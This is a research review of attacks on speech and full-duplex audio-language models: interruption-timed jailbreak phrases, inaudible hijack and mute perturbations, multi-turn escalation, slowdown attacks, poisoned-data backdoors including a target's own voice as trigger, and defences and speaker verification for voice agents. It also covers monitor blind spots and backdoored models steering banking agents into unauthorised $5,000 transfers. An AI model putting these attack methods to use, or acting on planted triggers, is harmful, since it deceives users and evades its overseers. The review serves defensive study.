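A standard safety test plays a harmful request, waits for the reply and has a judge score it. The user's stream is silent after the request, so the test doesn't cover interruptions. Suppose a man asks how to get past his neighbour's lock, and he cuts in after the assistant begins to refuse. The model then generates the rest of its reply from both the unfinished refusal and his new words.

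### Interrupting a refusal

Roh, Chandran and colleagues (*Duplex Jail*, September 2026) measured how much the timing of an interruption matters. They gave four open models 720 harmful requests in a synthetic voice, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard test set. They then played a short recorded phrase through the user's channel and varied only when it arrived.

The phrases are based on prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of a text model's answer, worded as if the model had agreed to help, and the model continues from there. A speaker can't edit the model's output, so the phrases are meant to get the model to continue as if it had agreed. In a first test of eight phrases on one model, PersonaPlex, four made harmful answers more common and four made them rarer, in one case reducing them to zero. Interrupting a model therefore doesn't by itself weaken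 its refusals.

The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that, with the most effective phrase, led to a harmful reply. PersonaPlex-RL is a further-trained version of PersonaPlex.

| Model | No phrase | At the end of the request | One second later | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio | 19.3% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
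| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2% | 34.2% | 15.3% | 40.3% |

The interruption raised the rate by 33.8 percentage points on PersonaPlex and 39.3 on PersonaPlex-RL. Most of that increase came from its wording, since the same phrase worked well even after the model had finished speaking. Timing added roughly another 9 to 11 points.

The evidence for a timing effect is weaker on HarmBench, which the researchers had not used to choose the phrase. There, an interruption half a second after the request raised the rate from 11.0% to 25.7% on PersonaPlex and from 14.7% to 27.0% on PersonaPlex-RL. But on PersonaPlex-RL, the rate was slightly higher when the phrase came at the end of the request (30.2%) or after the reply (28.3%).

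Software that monitored the model's text output and interrupted at the first sign of a refusal succeeded for 35.6% of AdvBench requests on PersonaPlex and 48.6% on PersonaPlex-RL. This was no better than interrupting after a fixed delay, so an attacker would not need to know when a refusal begins.

These rates don't show how often a refusal turned into compliance. The judge read a transcript of the whole response, so anything harmful that the model said before the interruption also counted.

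On FLM-Audio, a different phrase raised the rate from 19.3% to 29.6% when it came half a second after the request. The phrase probably didn't interrupt the model, since FLM-Audio had started speaking by then in only about 5% of trials recorded without the phrase. The model may have processed the phrase as the end of the request.

### Why BayLing-Duplex gave fewer harmful answers

The decrease on BayLing-Duplex is nearly as large as the increase on PersonaPlex. All three phrases that the researchers carried forward lowered BayLing-Duplex's rate on both sets of requests, by 18 to 30 points when the phrases came within a second of the request.

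Part of the explanation is that BayLing-Duplex started with a higher rate of harmful replies, so the rate had more room to fall. The researchers instructed both PersonaPlex models to refuse harmful requests, but ran BayLing-Duplex without this instruction because it made the model's output break down. Without any interruption, BayLing-Duplex gave harmful replies to 41.2% of the AdvBench requests.

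The interruption may then have cut those replies short. A model that stops speaking when the user speaks will also stop in the middle of harmful instructions, so the judge will find less harm in the transcript. Roh and colleagues raise this possibility and caution that the decrease does not show that the model is safer. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the rate fell only seven points when the phrase came at the end of the request, before most replies had begun, and hardly at all when it came after the reply. The four phrases that lowered PersonaPlex's rate may also have cut replies short.

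The phrase could also have caused BayLing-Duplex to answer the interruption and drop the request. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to score the speech before and after the interruption separately and count how many replies stopped early. They could also test an unrelated interruption, such as a question about the time. If it lowered the rate just as much, the wording of the jailbreak would not explain the decrease.

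Without that analysis, an average across the four models would mean little, because it would combine a real weakness in two related models with what may be an interrupted recording in a third. The experiment also used only one synthetic voice and tested no commercial models.

### Hijacking and silencing a model that is always listening

An attacker can also use a full-duplex model's open microphone to deliver an adversarial perturbation. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, tested this on one model built like Moshi. They used a standard model of hearing to calculate the masking threshold, below which louder speech should hide a sound from a listener, and kept each perturbation under it.

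The attacks were white-box and had three aims. The hijack made the model give a response the attacker chose. The mute attack pushed the model's own stream towards its silence tokens, and counted as a success if the model was active in less than 5% of frames over ten seconds. The jailbreak put a three-second sound before a harmful request.

The researchers then retrained the model to resist such changes. An attack has to push the encoder's features far enough that they round to different audio tokens. During training, the defence adds random noise to the features before rounding, with more noise in the directions in which features that share a token naturally vary. It also adds noise to the waveform, shaped like the masking threshold that limits the attacker. The training minimises

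*L* = *L*₀ + β · KL(*p*_clean ‖ *p*_noisy),

where *L*₀ is the ordinary training loss and the KL term measures how much the noise changes the model's predictions. The weight β sets how heavily the training penalises such changes. The table compares the result with adversarial training, an older defence that trains a model on attacks computed against it.

| Measure | No defence | Adversarial training | Latent smoothing |
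|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack success | 91.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Mute success | 88.4% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Jailbreak success | 76.2% | 15.8% | 9.1% |
| Hijack success in simulated rooms | 46.3% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Speech quality (automatic score) | 3.91 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Word error rate | 7.4% | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The quality score fell by 2.3%, and a measure of turn-taking dropped from 0.71 to 0.70. Training took about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training, and the finished model needs no extra computation. The shape of the noise seems to matter, because hijacks succeeded 13.6% of the time when the researchers spread the feature noise evenly in all directions.

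The attacks were adaptive. The attacker had the retrained model's weights and ran each search five times from different starting points. This is a stricter test than most defences in this field have faced, but a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. A common check is to loosen the limit on how much the attacker can change the audio until the attack nearly always succeeds. If it never does, the defence may be obstructing the search without removing the weakness. Shamsaie and Modarressi didn't loosen the limit past the masking threshold. They also didn't report how often the model refuses benign requests, so it may resist jailbreaks partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

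A second version of the defence repeats each decision 1,000 times with fresh noise and takes the most common result. It comes with a mathematical guarantee that a small enough change to the features cannot alter that result. The guarantee covers only changes up to about −26 dB relative to the masking threshold, which is about a twentieth of the amplitude of the strongest attack, and this limit depends on an estimate of how the encoder responds to sound. The attacks ran from −20 to 0 dB, so the low success rates in the table are experimental results that the guarantee does not cover.

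### Harm spread over several turns

Shamsaie and Modarressi also point out that an attacker could plant something early in a conversation and exploit it later, though none of their three attacks tests this. Researchers have studied the idea much more in text. In a method called Crescendo, the attacker makes a series of requests that gradually approach the harmful one, so no single message looks unsafe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes this method and a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, who used the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single-message attacks did not.

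Evidence that these attacks work by voice is limited. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* mentions a speech version of Crescendo that uses a judge to help reword requests and backs up after a refusal, but gives no success rate. The review also cites two studies of longer interactions and overstates what both found.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested whether audio-language models can spot harmful speech in other people's conversations. It did not attack an assistant, though it has been presented as evidence that attackers can get malicious instructions past safety filters by inserting them mid-conversation. Ivry and Watanabe started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time with unsafe content of varying kind and severity, which produced 24,000 dialogues. Each model then scored a dialogue's safety from 0 to 1.

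The results are still relevant because a service might use such a judge to monitor its calls. When Qwen2-Audio received both sound and transcript, an unsafe turn lowered its score by at least 0.23 on average at every level of severity. But moving the unsafe turn from the beginning of the conversation to the end changed this measure by an average of 0.29. With the transcript alone, the position changed it by only 0.03. An attacker who knew where a monitor was least sensitive could place the unsafe turn there, although the study didn't test this.

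In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Attacks Against Speech Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked five models multiple-choice questions about more than 10,000 recordings. When a model answered correctly, they contradicted it in a single typed follow-up, using anger, sarcasm, polite doubt, a distracting argument or an appeal to an expert. The review describes this second study as showing that prolonged deception gradually wears down a model's safety training, but the study did not test prolonged deception.

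Wu and colleagues report an average fall in accuracy of 24.3%, though the scores in their results table give an average fall of about 34 percentage points. The appeal to an expert lowered GPT-4o's accuracy the most. With that appeal, the model's accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 42% to 2%.

Some of this is ordinary obedience. Several follow-ups named another answer or asked for one, so a model could lose points by complying. The researchers also challenged only correct answers, so the scores leave out the mistakes a model would sometimes correct when challenged. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a caller who keeps insisting could get a model to abandon a refusal. Testing that would take an experiment that continues for many spoken turns and compares insistence with repeating the request.

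### Making a model run on or fall silent

An attacker may want a voice service to waste computing time or stop responding. There is little research on such attacks against audio-language models, but *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) altered recordings so that speech recognisers took up to 40 times as long to process them.

Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, extended the idea to three open end-to-end models. These models end a reply by generating a special token. If *p*ₜ is the probability of that token at step *t*, the expected length of the reply is

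E[*L*] = Σₜ *t* · *p*ₜ · (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₜ₋₁).

If the probability that a model ends its reply is 1 in 200 at every token, the average reply is 200 tokens long. Lowering that probability to 1 in 1,000 makes the average reply five times as long. The attack computes a small change to the recording that keeps this probability low.

With the change, 83% to 87% of recordings produced replies that reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. Random noise never produced a reply that long. The average reply grew from about 200 tokens to more than 900. Most of the extra length was silence and the words stayed much the same, so a user would hear a normal answer broken up by long gaps.

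The attack was white-box, and only 7% to 13% of the altered recordings worked on another model. MP3 compression also weakened it. Cheng and colleagues measured the length of replies and the memory they used, but not the delay for other customers, so they didn't demonstrate an outage. The limit on reply length also caps the damage, at about five times the normal output in these tests. Someone who controls their own input could waste as many resources by asking for a long story. The attack would be more useful to a third party who can alter recordings that many other people upload.

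Silencing a model may be the more practical threat to an individual user. The mute attack on the Moshi-style model did this directly, and an attacker can get a similar result with recordings that make a model claim it cannot process audio, or with the low-frequency signal that lowered several models' accuracy. A bystander might not need a computed sound, because talking nearby could stall a full-duplex model that stops whenever it picks up a voice. Dong and colleagues test whether models ignore irrelevant speech and keep talking when they should, but they use ordinary conversations in which no one is trying to keep the model quiet.

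## Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who plants a backdoor carries out most of the attack before the model reaches its users, and in one recent version never has to send the model any sound. Interrupting a model or hiding a command in a podcast, by contrast, requires getting a sound to the finished model.

### How a model learns a hidden rule

The chime that makes a shop's phone model approve refunds could be the work of a contractor who prepares the model's training data. He takes a few hundred recordings of callers, adds the chime to each, and changes the correct answer to "Refund approved". The shop then trains the model on everything he delivers. In simplified form, training looks for the weights that

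minimise Σᵢ *L*(*M*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *L*(*M*(*T*(*x*ⱼ)), *t*).

The first sum covers the untouched recordings and their correct answers *y*. The second covers the altered ones, where *T* adds the chime and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. The model learns to associate the chime with *t* because the chime predicts that answer perfectly. It still behaves normally without the chime, since the first sum penalises wrong answers on untouched recordings. This method is called data poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered.

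Researchers measure a backdoor's attack success rate only on inputs that contain the trigger. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the attacker's output. Researchers also measure how much accuracy the model loses on normal inputs. An attacker wants false activations and lost accuracy close to zero, because either could lead someone to investigate.

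*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trains a speaker recogniser to identify other people as a chosen person when a recording contains a click like that of a pen or keyboard. With 0.85% of the training recordings altered, the click worked 97.5% of the time, while accuracy on normal recordings fell only from 92.17% to 92.14%. Planting 50 backdoors in one model, each with its own click and target, required altering 16.6% of the recordings, and the average success rate fell to 66%.

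### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is an added sound, such as a tone, a click or birdsong. An attacker can also change the speech itself, for instance its pitch, speed, accent or emotion. A model can even learn to misbehave when speech carries the echo of a particular room.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, rebuilt seven backdoors from earlier studies in a model that recognises 251 speakers. The triggers were a tone, an ultrasonic signal, a natural sound, a musical effect, a change of pitch, an emotional voice and a room's echo. Each worked at least 95.8% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But the researchers altered 20% of the training recordings, far more than most outsiders could supply. They also played the tone, the natural sound and the room echo through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them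 on three phones. All three triggers worked every time, in ten recordings per phone.

Many speech models take audio at 16,000 samples a second, a rate that can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz. An ultrasonic trigger can therefore reach them only if the microphone first converts it to lower frequencies, as in the *DolphinAttack* experiments.

A backdoor triggered by a changed voice can require fewer poisoned recordings than one triggered by added noise. In *SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), noise triggers each needed 300 to 500 poisoned recordings and lowered accuracy by more than one point. Triggers that changed the pitch or sound of the voice needed 200 to 300 and lowered accuracy less. Balancing several triggers during training reduced the number to between 90 and 130 per trigger, but this requires the attacker to control the training procedure as well as the data.

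### Acoustic triggers in audio-language models

The models in those studies choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas an audio-language model generates a whole answer. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether acoustic triggers could make such a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They trained Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o to refuse harmful requests, but put a trigger in 5% of the requests and trained the models to answer those. The full set had 2,000 requests, so at most about 100 recordings contained a trigger.

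The table shows the average success rate across the three models. The last column gives the rate for recordings that were first run through software that keeps only human speech.

| Trigger | No defence | Non-speech sound removed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speaking rate | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100.0% | 76.3% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% |

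Without the trigger, the models with the speaking-rate, emotion and noise backdoors still refused at least 99% of harmful requests on average. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that audio models routinely adjust every recording to a standard level, which cancels a volume trigger. This is probably why the volume backdoor failed.

On requests from AdvBench, the accent backdoor succeeded 53% of the time, but the same models failed to refuse 45% of requests without the trigger. Most of the backdoor's apparent success may therefore reflect a general loss of safety rather than the accent trigger.

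Emotional triggers also need to be tested on an unpoisoned model, since Qian and Li found that a panicked voice could get harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio without any backdoor. Lin and colleagues don't include such a model in their main results, so it is unclear how much the emotion itself contributed. Emotion alone can't explain a success rate of 100%, but its effect matters more in the tests at lower poisoning rates, where emotional triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time with 3% of the data altered.

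The training loss also differed little with and without the poisoned examples, so a developer watching the training curves would probably miss the attack. Someone who read the examples might notice it, because they would find harmful answers among the refusals.

### Which part of the model carries the backdoor

Developers often build an audio-language model from an encoder and a language model that other teams trained, and then train a connector between them. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one of these parts is trained on poisoned data. They built a small model from the WavLM encoder, a connector and the language model TinyLlama. They designed the poisoned data so that a typewriter click would make the model either transcribe any speech as a fixed sentence or label any emotion as anger.

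| Part that learned from poisoned data | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder, other parts then trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector, other parts then trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned language model, other parts then trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

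The last three rows show the tests closest to downloading a tampered component and building on it. Only the encoder passed on a working backdoor, and only for emotion recognition. The figures of 19.1% and 17.2% are close to the result of guessing among six emotions.

The researchers suggest that training on clean data erases a backdoor when the correct answers clearly contradict the planted one. A correct transcript has almost nothing in common with the fixed sentence. Emotion is more ambiguous, and even the unpoisoned model identified it correctly only 61% of the time, so "angry" could remain a plausible answer after clean training.

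The researchers also tried a standard method of finding poisoned training examples, which sorts recordings by their internal features on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form their own group. The recordings mostly separated by the speaker's gender instead. Sorting them into four groups rather than two did isolate the poisoned ones, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, already knowing which recordings were poisoned.

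### A siren that disables a downloaded encoder

A backdoor doesn't have to produce a particular answer. In October 2026, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, described one that simply makes speech unintelligible to whatever system a developer builds on the encoder. If *E* is the encoder, *s* the trigger sound and *v* a fixed list of numbers unrelated to any speech, the attacker retrains the encoder to minimise

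κ · *D*(*E*(*x* + *s*), *v*) + *L*₀.

The distance *D* is small when the trigger pushes the features towards *v*, which wipes out information about the speech. *L*₀ keeps the features useful when there is no trigger, and κ balances the two terms. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's original training data or any knowledge of what its users will build.

The researchers altered two widely used encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, and adapted each to nine tasks. With a siren in the background, a transcription system built on the altered HuBERT got 98.4% of words wrong, compared with 14.4% for one built on the original. Without the siren, both had an error rate of 11.4%. Accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 77% to less than 1% when the siren sounded.

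The attack also worked over the air. One loudspeaker played speech and another played the siren, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The word error rate was 83% with the altered encoder and 25% with the original.

A real siren would set off this backdoor by accident, and users in a busy city might soon notice. The researchers therefore tried a beep followed by a bark, which produced an error rate of 82%, compared with only 12.5% for the same sounds in reverse order. The researchers did not test a full audio-language model, but such a model would have trouble recovering information its encoder had already destroyed.

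### When the trigger is somebody's voice

All of these attacks need someone to play a sound or alter a recording. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), also from October, removes that requirement. Its trigger is the ordinary voice of one targeted person, who activates the backdoor just by talking. The attacker needs some public recordings of that person and access to the model during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further.

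The researchers, at Imperial College London, trained each model in two stages. The first taught it to tell speakers apart while it continued to transcribe them. For speech recognisers, the loss was

*L* = *L*₀ + λ · *L*ₛ,

where *L*₀ measures transcription errors, *L*ₛ measures mistakes about who is speaking, and λ sets the weight of the second. In the next stage, they paired the target's recordings with the output they wanted and mixed in other people's speech with normal transcripts.

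Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning tool, then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. In the first experiment, the models were supposed to replace whatever she said with a fixed phrase. The table compares her results with the average for four other actors, Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling.

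| Model | Success, Judi Dench | Success, four other actors | False activation in the Dench test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 1.7% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 3.8% |

Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers, so the attack also threatens cascaded systems. The recogniser processes the voice before it produces the transcript, and a simple classifier could identify the target from Whisper's internal features with about 98% accuracy.

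The results for Dench on end-to-end models are not typical. Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral-Mini, which the researchers tested only with the other four voices, had average success rates of 18% and 19%. Success also varied between training runs. Zorz (2026), in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, notes that even the Dench figure is an average, and a single attempt could differ from it widely.

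Two minutes of real speech was enough, and using four or six minutes made almost no difference. The cloned speech helped, as the success rate on Whisper-medium was 72.6% without it. Background noise and mild echo lowered the success rate to between 81% and 84%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53%, though results varied very widely between runs.

A second experiment made a subtler change, adding or removing a "not" in the transcript of Dench's speech. A transcript could then record that she did not approve a payment when she had said that she did. This worked on 35% of suitable clips, but on only 12.6% without the first training stage. The fixed phrase worked about equally well with or without that stage.

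### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

In the third experiment, the speech models added a request for a $5,000 transfer to the end of their transcripts of Dench's speech. Whisper-medium did so for 93.2% of her clips and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for 77.4%. Krčo and colleagues then gave these transcripts to agents built on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in a simulated bank.

Their abstract says that the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases, but this doesn't match the averages in their results. With Whisper's transcripts, the rate ranged from 47.9% for Haiku to 82.3% for Opus. With Qwen's, GPT-4o reached 94.8%. These rates count only transcripts in which the insertion had worked. For Whisper and Opus, the chance that a clip of Dench's speech would lead to a transfer was therefore about

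0.932 × 0.823 = 0.77.

The agents received the request as part of the user's own message. A warning to distrust instructions in documents or recordings would not help, because nothing marked the extra sentence as coming from anyone but the user.

### Would anyone notice?

Krčo and colleagues describe the trigger as invisible in the transcript, but the output it produces is often easy to see. Anyone who rereads their dictated message will probably notice a request for $5,000 at the end. An added "not" is easier to overlook, and in a voice conversation the user may never see a transcript.

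A developer who tested the model before using it might also find evidence. The backdoor nearly doubled Whisper-medium's word error rate on one standard test, FLEURS, from 6.69% to 13.24%. The rate on another, LibriSpeech, rose only from 3.46% to 4.15%, but the researchers had used LibriSpeech recordings in training. A developer who compared the FLEURS result with the original model's would have good reason to be suspicious. However, the seller could claim that adapting the model for a specific use, such as medical dictation, had made it worse at other speech. Parakeet would raise less suspicion, since its error rate on FLEURS rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%.

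The Qwen models would be much harder to pass off as normal. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B produced the attacker's phrase for 26% of the FLEURS recordings, although the target was not speaking in any of them, and this rate varied greatly between training runs. The larger Qwen2.5-Omni-7B produced the phrase for 19%.

People who sound like the target can also set off the backdoor. With Naomi Watts as the target, the backdoor in Whisper-medium activated on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were most similar to hers. With Dench, the figure was 2.8%.

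When the trigger is a particular person's voice and the model has few false activations, the fault is difficult to reproduce. If an executive complains that the transcription software keeps changing her words, a technician who tests it with his own voice will find nothing wrong. An attacker who wants money may need only one successful transfer, so a backdoor that rarely activates could be more useful than one that activates every time.

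### Removing or blocking a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning, or further training on clean data, was the most effective remedy for the speaker-activated backdoor in Whisper-medium. In tests with Dev Patel's and Naomi Watts's voices, it lowered the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when the new data included no recordings of the target speaker. A company that adapts Whisper to its own needs might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there.

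Backdoors were harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Fine-tuning on one clean collection lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning on another almost eliminated the backdoor for Patel, but the one for Watts still worked 30% of the time unless the new data included her voice. A defender who doesn't know whom the backdoor targets can't be sure the data includes that person's voice.

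Yun and colleagues also had trouble removing their siren-triggered backdoor, which survived ordinary fine-tuning on ten hours of speech. Training on at least 80 hours, with many more updates, brought the word error rate below 20% but took about 13 times as long. Removing the parts of the network that seemed most sensitive to the trigger worked less well. It lowered the error rate with the siren from 98% to 37%, but doubled the error rate on normal speech to 23%.

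Mixing the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one can also do damage. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it removed the emotion backdoor from Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o without damaging either model. But Qwen2.5-Omni began to give false or irrelevant replies, and its score on trigger-free requests fell to 22% or less, whichever trigger had been planted.

Other defences process the incoming sound without changing the model. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) planted backdoors in Whisper with environmental sounds as triggers, and blocked most of them with software that detects human speech. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024), which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Peri and colleagues, tries to mask the frequencies that contain the trigger. Both approaches assume that the trigger is separate from the speech, so they have nothing to remove when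 the trigger is the speaker's own voice.

Voice anonymization, which disguises the speaker before the sound reaches the model, addresses that case more directly. Krčo and colleagues tested one method that shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive and another that transcribes the speech and reads it in a different voice. Both lowered the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to below 13%. The researchers then adapted the attack by adding anonymized recordings of the target to the training data, which raised the success rate to between 53% and 99%.

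The second method replaces the whole voice, so it is surprising that the backdoor could still recognise the target. It may have learned to react to the replacement voice instead. If so, it would activate for everyone who used the anonymizer and would soon attract attention. The rate at which other people's anonymized speech activates the backdoor would settle this, but Krčo and colleagues do not report it.

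Wang, Chen and colleagues' detector, STEP, can alter each recording in two ways and check whether the model's answer changes, without removing anything or looking inside the model. Mixing in another person's speech usually changes the answer, but a strong trigger can keep it the same. Adding noise or echo usually doesn't change the answer, but can do so by stopping a fragile trigger from working. STEP's error rate averaged 4.5% across the seven backdoors at the setting where it missed triggers and flagged normal recordings at equal rates. That would still produce many false alarms if attacks were rare, and each check requires 26 extra runs of the model. STEP also compares single labels, whereas an audio-language model can word the same answer in many ways.

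### How would an attacker get access?

Tampering with the training data is the most difficult route for an outside attacker. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that developers' growing reliance on outside suppliers and audio from the web has increased the risk of poisoned data. But in most of the experiments here, the attacker both changed the sound and replaced the correct answer with a false one. Someone who uploads a video controls the sound and perhaps the captions. If the developer discards the captions and generates new transcripts automatically, this removes the false answer.

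Scale is another obstacle, because an attacker would have to supply 5,000 hours of audio to alter 5% of a 100,000-hour collection. A company's fine-tuning set may be much smaller, and Lin and colleagues needed only about 100 recordings. A contractor who supplies such a set is therefore a more plausible attacker than a stranger who posts clips online.

Publishing a tampered model is even more realistic. Yun and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public encoder, plants the backdoor, uploads the new version to a model-sharing site and waits for developers to use it. This is close to how developers already exchange speech models, and the attacker needs no access to any company. Developers would need a reason to choose the tampered copy over the original, however, such as better performance in a particular language. A company can avoid this attack by downloading the original from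 its maker and checking that the file matches the published one, unless it needs someone else's adapted version.

The speaker-activated attack could also happen this way, or an insider could plant the backdoor. The attack is most dangerous to companies that run a model exactly as they received it, since further training may remove the backdoor. For a company that only uses a model through a supplier's servers, the risk depends on the supplier's controls, which customers can rarely inspect.

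Researchers have begun to study whether poisoned text posted publicly would reach a finished training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures whether material planted on public discussion pages survives web crawling, text extraction and filtering. The audio studies instead assume that the altered recordings are already in the training data or that the attacker already controls the model.

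## Who is speaking: impersonation and permission to act

A speaker-activated backdoor works because a speech model can learn to recognise one person's voice. The same ability could protect users by letting a voice agent recognise its owner and ignore strangers' commands. But most audio-language models are poor at judging whether two recordings come from the same person, and identifying the speaker is not enough to decide whether an agent should act.

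### Four questions before a payment

Suppose Maria has connected her bank account to a voice agent in her living room, and her teenage daughter, a babysitter and guests also use the agent. It picks up the words "Send Marco two hundred euros." Before it acts, it has to establish whether the speech was addressed to it, who spoke, whether the voice was real, and whether that person may order this payment.

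The agent can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. Suppose Maria is on the phone telling her sister to send Marco the money, and the agent takes this as a command. The voice is real and belongs to someone allowed to make payments, but she wasn't talking to the agent. Or her daughter gives the order, and the agent mistakes her for Maria. A caller on speakerphone could also play a clone of Maria's voice that sounds enough like her to pass the check on who is speaking. If the babysitter asks, the agent might identify her correctly but treat permission to use the device as permission to spend Maria's money.

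In their survey of security risks, Wang and colleagues express part of this as a formula. The agent infers the speaker *ŝ* and the addressee *d̂* from the sound, and a policy *P* then decides whether to allow the requested action *u* in context *c*:

*â* = *P*(*ŝ*, *d̂*, *u*, *c*).

A security failure occurs when the agent allows an action that the same policy would have refused if the agent had correctly identified the speaker and addressee. This definition covers the cases of Maria's phone call, her daughter and the clone. It excludes the babysitter case because the agent identified both correctly and the policy wrongly allowed the payment, so better speech processing would not have prevented it.

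### How well models recognise a speaker

Speaker verification scores how closely a new recording matches a stored sample and accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects the real speaker more often. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system is as likely to accept an impostor as to reject the real speaker. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

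An audio-language model answers in words, so researchers need a way to turn its answer into a score. Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, asked models how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that two recordings had the same speaker. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, asked a yes-or-no question and used the model's internal probabilities:

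*s* = log *P*(Yes) − log *P*(No).

Both teams used VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube. The table gives equal error rates on the dataset's standard test and on a harder one that never pairs a man's voice with a woman's.

| System | Standard test | Hard test | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, a specialised system | 0.9% | 1.0% | Thebaud and colleagues |
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 38.9% | Thebaud and colleagues |
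| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.0% | 44.7% | Li, Liang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 44.3% | Thebaud and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, trained for this task | 4.4% | 9.4% | Li, Liang and colleagues |

At GPT-4o's error rate, Maria's agent would accept more than one in five strangers and reject Maria just as often. The specialised system would make each mistake about once in 110 attempts. GPT-4o's much worse result on the hard test suggests it relies on broad traits. When it named a speaker's gender, it was right 97% of the time, but gender doesn't distinguish Maria from her daughter.

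The scoring method may exaggerate the gap, because no model used more than 16 different confidence scores. But the untrained Qwen model still had an error rate of 32% with the finer score used by Li, Liang and colleagues. Qwen2-Audio answered "Yes" to every pair. The commercial models in the table also predate GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live.

Training can close much of the gap. Li, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen's audio encoder to distinguish 5,994 speakers, then trained its language model to compare pairs of recordings. Thebaud and colleagues instead fed the specialised system's output into a small language model, TinyLLaMA, and reached an error rate of 1.9% on the standard test.

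A model with a low equal error rate can still wrongly match many different speakers by default. On CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese speech, the trained Qwen model's equal error rate was 16.7%, but that figure depends on choosing the best threshold for those recordings. When the model gave whichever answer it rated more likely, it declared 65% of the pairs with different speakers to be the same person. Even on the original VoxCeleb test, asking the question in Chinese instead of English raised false matches from 6% to 20%.

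Celebrity interviews also differ from orders given across a living room. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested harder conditions, with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. When the distance from the microphone varied, a version of Kimi-Audio trained for the task was right 81% of the time and ECAPA-TDNN 88%. On clips shorter than two seconds, as a spoken approval like "Yes, send it" would be, Kimi-Audio did slightly better, at 81% against 79%, but both were wrong about one time in five.

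### Why a household can't enrol everyone

A voiceprint is a stored summary of a person's voice, usually a list of numbers that a system computes from a recorded sample. Maria can easily enroll her own voice, but not all of her guests will record samples before asking for the weather. A sample recorded close to a phone may also match poorly when the same person later speaks from across the room.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, argue that checking each request against registered voices is unworkable for a shared assistant. Either every potential speaker must register in advance, or the system must keep users' histories strictly apart, which prevents the household from usefully sharing an assistant. They propose that the model itself keep track of who told it what.

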